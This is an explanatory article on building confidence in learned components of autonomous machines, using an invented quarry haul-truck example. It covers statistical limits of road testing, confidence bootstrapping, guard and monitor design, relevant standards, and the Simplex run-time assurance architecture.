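# Using a conventionally assured system to build confidence in a learned component of an autonomous system

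## The idea, and why learned components need it

Many autonomous machines now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A neural network that plans a vehicle's path is an example. Most of the established methods for showing that ordinary safety software is trustworthy do not carry over to such a network. Engineers can instead start from a trusted mechanism, a system already assured by conventional methods, such as a certified braking system. The trusted mechanism contains and checks the learned component while evidence about that component builds up.

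In an invented example, with invented figures, haul trucks carry rock to a crusher inside a fenced quarry. A learned planner drives them at up to 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. Each truck also has a certified laser scanner and a conventional program that can brake at 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.4 s. The operator wants to run a pilot with 5 trucks for 24 months, and on the first morning the site manager has to decide whether the trucks may move. The supplier can offer simulations and some laps of a test track, but no truck has yet hauled a load at this quarry. Much of the evidence that the planner is safe can only come from running the trucks, so they will stay in the yard if the manager waits for proof. Taking the supplier's word instead would put people on the site at risk.

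The size of the pilot follows a worked example from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, in which a hypothetical fleet starts with five vehicles for 24 months. They count a heavy truck in an open-face mine among the easier autonomous vehicles to assess, since it does a limited job in a protected place, and put a car for sale to millions of drivers at the other extreme.

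### How ordinary safety software earns trust

Engineers assure the quarry's braking program in the conventional way. They begin with written requirements, for instance that the brakes must come on within 0.4 s when the scanner reports an object inside the stopping distance. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, so that no code is missing or unjustified. Colleagues review the code, and testers derive test cases from the requirements and run them. If the program is small enough, someone may also prove mathematically that it meets its specification for every possible input.

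Civil aviation relies heavily on evidence of this kind. Its rules imply a probability of catastrophic failure of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but Bishop and colleagues explain that, for design faults in software, Western regulators accept compliance with DO-178C, a guideline on good development practice, rather than asking for a demonstration of that figure. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production plus independent checks, including statistical testing. Such evidence is not infallible. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

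The difficulty with a learned planner starts with writing its requirements. Requirements for the whole vehicle are easy enough to write. For example, *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) gives one for an experimental NASA rover, which must keep moving along its path until it reaches a traffic cone. At the next level down, somebody would have to state which of all possible camera images contain a traffic cone. Nobody can write that rule, which is largely why people train networks to recognize such objects. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, call perception algorithms notoriously difficult to specify, let alone verify.

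The lack of a detailed specification also affects the later steps. There is nothing to trace, and a reviewer who inspects the network finds many numbers, none of which implements a requirement by itself. Tests still find faults, but they cover a finite set of runs, and the network has no readable branches to help a tester choose cases.

Researchers can sometimes prove that no small change to a particular image will alter the network's classification of it, but such proofs don't provide enough assurance. Bloomfield and colleagues object that the size of a "small change" is arbitrary, and that nobody can list in advance all the images around which the property ought to hold. Seven years later, *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still describes the available guarantees as often dependent on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

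*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) deals with one exception, networks whose inputs take a limited set of discrete values. An engineer can run every allowed input through such a network, compare each output with a formally defined right answer, and correct every discrepancy. A planner that works from laser scans of a quarry has far too many possible inputs for that. Engineers can also still use ordinary methods to check the ordinary code around a network, and that code needs checking. Bloomfield and colleagues found memory leaks and potential divisions by zero in YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program.

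In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a specialist workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". They write that systems built on explicit symbols and rules are often easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better. Statistical guarantees are the obvious substitute for proof, but according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), they may miss rare events, and engineers find them hard to combine with the verification of traditional software in the same system.

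### What the manager has to show

The mishap is the harmful event whose probability the manager wants to bound. In the quarry, it might be a truck striking a person, another vehicle or a structure. Bishop and colleagues would ideally count potential accidents as well as actual ones, but they concede that an assessor may have to consider only serious accidents, because those are the ones people report.

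A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. It can be a whole trip to the crusher or a single encounter with an obstacle, provided the assessor sticks to one definition. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. If the five trucks together meet 100 obstacles a day (another invented figure) and the braking system has a pfd of 1 in 10,000, it will fail about once every 100 days. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite British nuclear guidelines under which the assumed pfd of safety-critical software could never be better than 1 in 10,000. Nuclear plants get the rest of their safety from separate, redundant layers of protection.

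The manager's reasoning belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The top claim for the quarry might be that five trucks can run inside the fence for 24 months with an acceptably small chance of a mishap. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the brakes stop a loaded truck on a wet slope, with the brake tests as evidence. The argument applies only to the stated use, so it would be worthless for the same truck on a public road.

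### Why driving alone cannot settle it

Perhaps the manager could skip the argument and let the vehicles drive until their record is convincing. The best-known calculation of how long that takes is in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars. Its benchmark is the American human driver, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of getting through a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the probability of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. Now suppose that the cars are only as safe as the benchmark. Rⁿ is then the chance that they produce n clean miles anyway. If they are worse than the benchmark, the chance is smaller still. To claim with confidence C that the cars do better, Rⁿ has to be as small as 1 − C:

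C = 1 − Rⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.00, and ln(R) is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the first by the second gives n ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Five quarry trucks running at full speed around the clock for 24 months would cover about 1.6 million miles, or about 0.6% of it.

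That is the best case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

The 400-year figure assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the figure silly and points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and such a fleet would pass 275 million miles in under six months. But someone would have to decide to put 100,000 cars on the road before having the evidence meant to inform that decision. If the cars turned out to be ten times as dangerous as the average driver, they would kill about 30 people over those 275 million miles.

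Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven nearly that far, logging 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It still reports no separate result for deaths, because that is too few miles for a statistically significant comparison in the areas it serves. The total also combines miles from many software releases, whereas the RAND calculation assumes that the vehicle does not change.

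There is ample driving data on more common events. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles. These results are strong, but they became available only after the cars were deployed. Waymo bases the decision to release a version on its safety case, then uses the road data to check that process.

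Littlewood and Strigini had made the general argument in 1993, with aircraft in mind. They ask what an observer should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer who brings no prior belief about the failure rate, they derive the probability that the next t hours will also be free of failure:

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours requires observing 10⁹ of them first, which is about 114,000 years. By the same formula, if the quarry manager started with no prior belief and ran a pilot of 120 truck-months without a failure, he or she could be 95% confident about only the next 6.3 truck-months, or between five and six weeks with five trucks.

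The solution is to start with a well-founded belief, and Littlewood and Strigini consider where one might come from. A good development method helps less than its advocates suppose. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing was known about it beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Running two separately built versions of the program side by side helps somewhat, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

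Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the achieved mean time to failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Each repair may also introduce a new fault.

Their target was extreme. Operating experience still adds a modest amount to whatever confidence was there before, and the paper does not claim otherwise. In the message Jones was replying to, Strigini makes the same point about cars, that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could justify before it.

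### The bootstrapping loop

A manager who cannot be certain about a system's whole lifetime can instead seek enough confidence for the next stretch of operation. If no mishap occurs during that stretch, the evidence from it justifies more confidence, which permits further operation. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". It is unrelated to the statistical method called bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling a set of data.

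Strigini's 2021 lecture slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, give a numerical example of the loop. Suppose one vehicle runs for a year without a mishap, and this justifies sufficient confidence in five more vehicle-years, which could be five vehicles running for one year. If those also pass without a mishap, the record is six vehicle-years, which supports another thirty.

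The multiple of five comes from conservative Bayesian inference, a method that derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with a partly specified prior belief. At that multiple, confidence of no mishap is roughly 95%, but only for someone who began 90% sure that the system has no fault that could ever cause one. With the same clean record and about the same level of confidence, the manager with no prior belief got a multiple of one nineteenth, so initial trust made the multiple almost a hundred times larger.

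So the loop needs substantial confidence to start with, and a learned planner cannot provide it. Hardly anyone could claim to be 90% sure that a neural network contains no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think a simple device that brakes for obstacles could plausibly earn that kind of confidence in a restricted setting such as a mine, though they decline to say the same for cars in ordinary traffic.

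### Two claims that people confuse

When a trusted device is there to keep the planner from causing a collision, "safe" can mean two things. It can mean that the guarded system is safe, so the truck is unlikely to cause a mishap with its planner, scanner and brakes working together. It can also mean that the learned component is trustworthy, so the planner would drive acceptably by itself. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

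The planner might mistake heaps of pale rock for open road and drive at them several times a shift. Each time, the scanner would detect the heap and the truck would brake to a stop. After 24 months without a collision, the manager could fairly say that the guarded trucks had been safe. But it would be reckless to conclude that the planner no longer needs the scanner, since the record is clean largely because the scanner stopped the trucks.

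The gap between the claims also makes the approach practical. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that engineers can place explicit boundaries around an opaque learned component and verify those boundaries, without completely verifying the component. In one case from the report by Farrell and colleagues, a project on drones that inspect underground mines similarly centred its safety work on a single fallback, the drone's ability to retrace its path and land after a failure such as the loss of its signal.

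The manager must still consider the planner when arguing that the trucks are safe. Strigini notes that the safety gained from a monitor depends on which hazardous states the main controller gets into. If a planner heads for obstacles in plain view, the scanner can easily detect them in time. Another planner might cut corners close to a rock wall, so that obstacles come into view too late for any brake to stop the truck. The same scanner could have a perfect record with the first planner and fail with the second, so a safety claim always applies to a particular pair of planner and scanner.

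A trusted mechanism can serve in three ways. It can act as a guard, monitoring the running system and overriding the learned component when danger is near, as the quarry's scanner and braking program do. It can act as a reference, producing outputs for engineers to compare with the learned component's, whether or not it can intervene. It can also be a source of prior confidence, giving the assessor a justified belief about the guarded system before the first truck moves, which later evidence of safe operation can build on.

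## Choosing a trusted mechanism and assuring it

A device can be certified to a high standard and still be the wrong guard. For example, a certified speed limiter would hold a quarry truck to 8 m/s but would not stop it for a person standing in its path. So the manager has to ask whether a scanner and braking program could do the job at all before checking how carefully the supplier built them.

Much of the practical guidance on this question comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), a set of notes by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), gives tests for whether a guard is feasible. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) then built those tests into safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory.

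### Whether a guard is feasible

A guard keeps the machine within a region of behaviour. That region must be safe, allow the machine to do useful work, and be one that engineers can describe in terms that are easier to assure than the learned component. These demands conflict. For example, keeping a truck parked is safe but prevents it from doing any work. "Drive as a careful operator would" describes useful driving, but nobody can turn it into a specification. "Always keep enough clear ground ahead to stop" meets the demands better, because it depends on the truck's speed, its brakes and the distance to the nearest object, all of which engineers can measure.

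The guard must also detect that the machine is leaving the region while there is still time to act, and there must be an effective recovery action. The templates list correcting the course, continuing at reduced speed, halting temporarily, and aborting the task and returning to the start. If every sensor fails, the simplest strategy is to slow down and stop. Ground vehicles have a large advantage over aeroplanes here, because they can stop and are usually safe once they have.

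Even a feasible guard misses some signs of error. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a tiny change in a learned component's input can greatly change its output, which is often a sign of error. If all the outputs stay inside the permitted region, the guard may never react. For example, a planner could waver between the left and right sides of a haul road for weeks without coming too close to anything. That may do no harm while the guard works, but it means that a lack of guard interventions is weak evidence that the planner is stable.

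### Environment, health and behaviour guards

The templates sort guards by what they monitor. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the learned component is known to perform badly. For example, a light sensor can ground a camera-guided drone at dusk, and a dust meter could stop a quarry truck in heavy dust.

Large changes such as darkness are easy to measure, but subtle ones are much harder. One technique trains a network to give a confidence value, c, with each prediction. During training, engineers score the blend cP + (1 − c)T, where P is the network's prediction and T is the correct answer, and add a penalty for low confidence. The network therefore does best by reporting low confidence only where it is likely to be wrong. The resulting c can flag unfamiliar situations, but it is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and repeat this whenever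 the model changes.

A health guard checks the learned component itself for signs of trouble. It might make 100 slightly altered copies of an input, mainly changing the features that most influenced the answer, and count how many copies still produce the same answer. If only 60 do, the answer is fragile. But a network can also be consistently wrong. If the input shows a kind of machine that was absent from the training data, the network may give all 100 copies the same wrong label, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise against using this check without other guards.

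A behaviour guard compares what the system does with stated bounds. The quarry's scanner and braking program form one, because they compare the truck's speed with the clear distance ahead. Such a guard can work without information about how the planner makes decisions, but somebody has to know the right bounds, and these can change with conditions. A speed that is safe on dry gravel may be unsafe in rain. Bounds are also harder to set close to a network's raw output, where a small change in input can legitimately produce a very different result.

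### The argument for a guarded system

The templates' worked example is a learned sensor that recognizes objects in camera images. In the quarry, the learned component is the planner. The safety case contains separate claims that the learned component has some stated property, that the guards detect departures from the permitted region, and that the recovery action then works.

The claim about the learned component can be modest. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues considered it plausible that a tracking system using 2021 technology identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. That is not reliable enough for a car to depend on alone, so safety depends mostly on the guard and the recovery action, which need stronger assurance than the sensor does. The example therefore uses no machine learning in its guards and conventional software for recovery. Engineers can then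 support the assurance of both with the usual requirements, design documents and test reports.

The difficult part is the side claim, the templates' term for the justification for inferring a larger claim from several smaller ones. Here it must establish that the learned component, guard and recovery action together give the whole system the required property. Suppose the planner performs as stated, the scanner reliably detects any object within 12 m, and the brakes reliably stop the truck in 14 m. The truck can still hit an object in its path, even though all three claims are true. Reviewing each component separately would not reveal this fault, because it arises from the stopping distance being longer than the detection range.

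### How the argument can fail

A reason to doubt a claim is called a defeater. A defeater can contradict the claim, as when the truck fails to stop in a brake test, or weaken the evidence for it, as when every brake test turns out to have taken place on dry ground. Adelard collected defeaters for the guard design at workshops with British defence staff and specialists from the United States and Germany.

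Many of these problems are familiar from ordinary engineering. A software library may contain a fault, or the guard may take too long to finish its checks. The tests may have covered only part of the permitted region, perhaps in a simulation that was too crude. Guards can also go out of date as the site changes or the sensors age. The usual remedies are more evidence, a simpler guard or a narrower claim.

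A guard that brakes too readily wastes time and, less obviously, can be dangerous. In the quarry, a scanner might mistake a plume of dust for a wall and stop a loaded truck abruptly on a slope, with a human-driven water tanker close behind. Staff who see ten false stops a shift may also start clearing them without looking. Making the guard less sensitive reduces these risks but increases the chance of missing a real obstacle. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend analysing that trade-off for the wider system, because each false stop would count as harmless in a test of the guard alone.

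Reviewers can never be sure that a list of defeaters is complete. The templates leave a detailed process for finding defeaters systematically to further research, so a safety case still depends on how thoroughly its reviewers have searched for them.

### Closed sites and open roads

A guard that is nearly sufficient in one place can be badly inadequate in another. Bishop and colleagues label vehicles like the mine truck type Z, with a self-moving factory crane and a driverless metro train as other examples. Self-driving cars for sale to the general public are type A.

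The confidence an assessor might have in a simple braking device on a type Z vehicle is a probability of perfection, which is the assessor's probability that the device has no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. This probability never reaches 1, because people can misunderstand hazards and make mistakes in verification. Safety requirements may be extreme even on a closed site. Bishop and colleagues give the example of vehicles that carry dangerous materials inside a chemical plant.

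Type A vehicles are harder to guard because dangerous situations in traffic can be too complex for a simple device to detect or escape, and because customers expect to arrive about as quickly as with a human driver. Bishop and colleagues still do not rule out that a manufacturer will build a guard that engineers can verify against the full range of traffic hazards.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey, contrasts two examples. A mobile robot on a factory floor must not hit anyone, and a guard can ensure this by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any object that its laser detects. A car's emergency braking system has to stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal cannot distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, and a car that stopped for every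 detected object would be of little use.

Recovery is harder on the road as well. According to the survey, emergency braking may itself be unsafe on a highway, and handing control to a human is hazardous in situations that need a fast reaction. A type A vehicle can therefore struggle with all of the feasibility tests.

### Where the guard gets its information

If a laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a van, an engineer might feed the guard the output of the car's own perception network, but the guard would then inherit that network's errors. When the network misses a pedestrian, it reports an empty road, and the guard correctly calculates from that report that there is ample room to stop and does not intervene. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional guards are often designed on the assumption that such reports are correct.

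A more sophisticated rule can still depend on faulty perception. The TIGARS notes by Bloomfield and colleagues place Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of equations for safe driving, at the complex end of the range of guards. Its safe-distance calculations need the positions and speeds of other road users. If a faulty perception network supplies these, the car can crash even though the equations are correct.

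Separate sensors partly solve this problem. The 2025 survey describes one system that uses a laser to check the shapes in a network's labelled image, and another that uses a second camera to find objects the first one missed. Such checks work well for errors of geometry but are little help with errors of meaning, since a laser can confirm that a road sign is there but not whether the network has read it correctly.

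Even with separate sensors, a single cause can defeat both the learned component and the trusted mechanism, which is called a common-cause failure. A shared sensor is the most obvious example, but different sensors can also perform poorly in the same conditions, as lasers and cameras both do in thick dust. A fault in a shared power supply can shut down the planner's computer and the guard's at the same time. Brakes that springs apply and power holds off would then stop the vehicle. A shared map can give both the planner and the guard the wrong position for the edge of a quarry road after blasting has moved it.

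Shared specifications are harder to notice than shared hardware. If the original hazard analysis describes people only as standing or walking, the team that trains the planner and the team that writes the braking program may both overlook somebody kneeling to repair a hose. Tests derived from the same analysis will not reveal the mistake, even if the two systems run on separate hardware.

Bloomfield and colleagues show how much the assumption of independence matters. If five sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9 (two measures of accuracy), and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them raises both figures to 0.991. Rain may make all five less accurate, but their errors will probably differ, and the disagreement reveals the problem. An object missing from all their training data is worse, because all five may miss it, leaving no disagreement to reveal the error. The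 TIGARS notes advise developers never to assume independence and to base estimates of correlation on experiments where possible. Multiplying the planner's failure probability by the guard's is therefore not a sound way to estimate how often both will fail together.

### Whether a learned monitor can be the trusted mechanism

On open roads, a second network could check the first, but early results were discouraging. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three such monitors. One examined a classifier's input images, another its internal activity and the third its output confidence. The tests used 79 datasets that mixed familiar images with unfamiliar ones, including new kinds of object, snow, fog, sensor faults and images altered to fool the network. Whenever a monitor raised an alarm, the system discarded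 the classifier's answer.

They scored the monitors on a scale from −1 to 1, on which 0 is no better than chance, and concluded that on average the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Individual scores varied widely. With pictures of German traffic signs, the monitor that examined input images scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. On familiar traffic signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor cut the score to between 0.50 and 0.64 because false alarms led to so many correct answers being rejected.

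The experiment is old and its classifier had only about 100,000 parameters, so it doesn't show how well the best detectors of 2026 perform. But the monitor performed so differently in snow and fog that an engineer who had tested it only in snow would have had no warning of how it would behave in fog.

Dozens of methods existed by the time of the 2025 survey, but Ferreira and colleagues found that the research did not support definitive conclusions about which ones work. Experimental results conflicted, and researchers evaluated their methods in different ways. Accurate estimates of a network's uncertainty would in theory be enough, but the methods that provably produce them are too slow for a moving vehicle.

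One problem is that many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may scarcely appear in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that does appear in the data, because of how its developers set up the training. A monitor that compares new images with the training data has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign but much less chance of flagging the one the network failed to learn.

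Hodge and colleagues use detection of unfamiliar inputs to support a safety argument at several stages of development and operation. That role is reasonable, but detection would be a poor foundation for the argument, because assuring the monitor raises all the same difficulties as assuring the planner. A learned monitor would be acceptable if engineers could verify it, for example by checking a small network's behaviour on every allowed input. For other learned guards, options suggested in the 2021 templates include restricting the design to verifiable algorithms and arguing from measured reliability instead of correctness.

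A learned monitor can still be useful as an extra layer. In the quarry, it could be allowed to slow a truck or request a stop, but not to release the brakes or suppress the scanner's output. If it missed a hazard, the truck would still be as well protected as it would be without the monitor, though false alarms would still need watching.

### What the standards accept

The conventional part of such a system has an established route to approval. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels and requires stricter methods at higher levels. Its second edition was published in 2010. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, still cited that edition in October 2026.

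*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives guidance on designs that mix conventional and learned parts. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The quarry trucks are a clear example of the third. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements that a supplier could claim to meet.

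Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses, to be applied alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a function is inadequate even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both standards for AI components. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, developers should first decide which parts of a design stay under ISO 26262 and which need the tailored process in ISO/PAS 8800, as the AI system and its models do.

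*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a verifiable monitor around an AI component can count as one of the independent safety mechanisms that ISO 26262 requires, if it detects enough of the failures and triggers a safe state. This reading is sensible, but it comes from the designers of such a monitor, and a certifier would still have to accept the evidence for a particular car.

Aviation standards covered the guard design early. ASTM F3269, a 2017 standard practice for drones, describes how to bound the flight behaviour of an aircraft that contains functions too complex to assure conventionally. Adelard adapted its own design from this standard. Assuring the learned part has taken longer. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, has worked on this since 2019. Its main document is ARP6983/ED-324.

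EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) released a draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also lists two companion documents, supporting information for ED-324 and an analysis of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as drafts due in June 2027.

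In 2020 the TIGARS notes warned that developers could not rely on standards to assure learned components. There is now much more guidance, and putting a conventional guard around a learned component has official recognition. Developers still have to show in a safety case that their guard is good enough for their particular machine.

### Applying the tests to the quarry scanner

A safe and useful region exists for the trucks. On the invented figures, a truck at 8 m/s travels 3.2 m during the 0.4 s delay and then 10.7 m while braking at 3 m/s², so it needs about 14 m of clear ground. Most haul roads have that much, and the rule is far simpler than any we could write about the planner.

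The scanner's certified range has to exceed the longest distance the trucks need to stop, for dark and dirty objects as well as bright ones. If the braking figure applies to level ground, a 10% downhill slope reduces it by about 1 m/s² and increases the stopping distance to about 19 m. Two trucks that meet head-on need at least 28 m between them to stop, even on level ground. The trucks also have to slow down for blind corners.

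A drop is a worse problem, because a scanner that sweeps a level plane detects only things that rise into that plane, and the edge of a quarry road does not. The manager could have earth banks built along the edges, high enough for the scanner to detect. The banks would then be part of the safety case, and somebody would have to inspect them after heavy rain.

Stopping is usually a good recovery action here, but a truck should not wait beneath a loose rock face or inside a blasting zone, and human drivers behind it need to keep their distance. The manager also has to ask the supplier what the planner and the guard share. Even if each has its own laser, dust can blind both. The braking program should therefore treat a blocked or missing scan as an obstacle, and the site should water its roads on dry days to reduce false stops.

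With those measures, the scanner is a credible guard against collisions on approved roads at up to 8 m/s with objects tall enough to reach its scanning plane. A person lying on the ground may be below that plane, so the safety case needs another protection for them, such as a rule that nobody walks on the haul roads while the trucks are running.

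## Running the learned component behind a guard

The quarry's scanner and braking program can protect people only if they can take control of a truck from the planner while there is still room to stop. Engineers usually do this with the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for safely upgrading control systems while they run. Lui Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

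### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which does the job well but which nobody has verified, and a baseline controller, which engineers have verified and which only has to keep the machine safe. In the quarry these are the planner and the braking program. Switching logic, which engineers also verify, decides which of the two is in control. It repeats the same steps in every control period, the short interval between one command and the next:

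1. The sensors measure the truck's speed and the clear distance ahead.
2. The planner proposes a command, such as holding 8 m/s.
3. The switching logic predicts where the truck would be, and how fast it would be going, if it obeyed that command for one period.
4. If the braking program could still stop the truck safely from there, the command goes to the wheels. Otherwise the logic discards it and the braking program takes over.

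Suppose the truck starts in a state from which the brakes can stop it in time. The check passes only commands that leave the truck in another such state. If a command fails the check, the braking program takes over while the truck can still stop in time. The truck can therefore always stop in time, whatever the planner proposes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) make this argument for any primary controller, including a neural network or a human, in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and university researchers.

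The proof assumes that the brakes, scanner and obstacles behave as the engineers modelled them. Hobbs and colleagues also think that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with a guard. The guard must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so a crash that stops the switching logic removes the protection.

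The best-known guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

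### The recoverable region

A system can satisfy every safety rule and still be unable to avoid an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the safety constraints, from recoverable ones. The recoverable region is the set of admissible states from which the baseline controller can keep the system inside that region for ever. The guard has to keep the machine inside the recoverable region, so it must act well before anything is visibly wrong.

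For a truck approaching a stationary obstacle, one inequality describes the region:

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

Here d is the clear distance ahead, v the speed, τ the delay before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration they then provide. The truck covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. With the figures invented for the quarry example, a truck moving at 8 m/s stops in 3.2 + 10.7 = 13.9 m, which is the earlier figure of about 14 m.

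The guard should intervene before the distance falls below 13.9 m, because it does not check the distance continuously. Suppose it checks ten times a second (another invented figure) and measures 14.0 m between the truck and a rock. The inequality holds, so the planner stays in control. By the next check the truck is 13.2 m away. The delay uses up 3.2 m, leaving 10 m for braking, and the truck hits the rock at 2 m/s. To prevent this, the guard should allow for the 0.8 m the truck travels in one control period and intervene at any distance below 14.7 m.

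The prediction must also allow for whatever the planner might do during that period. A truck travelling at 6 m/s needs 8.4 m to stop, or 9.0 m if it first travels for another tenth of a second at that speed. If the planner accelerates at 1 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the truck needs 9.2 m. A common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable region on all sides by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the period.

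These checks need very little computing. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that their guarantees are only as good as the description of the region, and that a restrictive description makes the guard intervene unnecessarily.

### Wet ground and moving people

The required distance depends heavily on the brakes. Suppose rain reduces the deceleration from 3 to 2 m/s², and a 10% downhill slope reduces it by about another 1 m/s². The following figures are invented or calculated from invented ones, and they leave out the extra distance for looking ahead.

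| Road | Deceleration | Stopping distance from 8 m/s | Highest safe speed with 13.9 m clear | Impact speed if the guard assumes a dry, level road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 3 m/s² | 13.9 m | 8.0 m/s | No impact |
| Wet, level | 2 m/s² | 19.2 m | 6.7 m/s | 4.6 m/s |
| Wet, downhill | 1 m/s² | 35.2 m | 4.9 m/s | 6.5 m/s |

The last column shows what happens if the guard calculates correctly but uses the wrong braking figure. On the wet slope, it would intervene at 13.9 m, as designed, and the truck would still hit the obstacle at more than 80% of its original speed.

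A guard that only measures distances cannot detect how slippery the road is. The site could set the guard to assume the worst road conditions all year, have a supervisor select a wet-weather setting, or require each truck to make a test stop at the start of a shift. The first option is the simplest to verify but slows work the most. The second depends on the supervisor remembering to change the setting, so the truck should start each shift in the wet-weather setting and leave it only when the supervisor confirms that the road is dry.

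The inequality also assumes that the obstacle stays still. A truck takes about 3.1 s to stop from 8 m/s on dry ground, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 4.6 m. The guard would then need about 18.5 m. It cannot protect somebody who steps out from behind a rock 5 m ahead, so the site has to keep people away from such places by other means.

### Switching and filtering

Simplex switches between the planner's command and full braking. In the other main approach, the guard filters the command, making the smallest change that keeps the truck safe. If the planner commands an increase in speed but the guard can allow no more than a steady speed, the truck holds its speed instead of braking.

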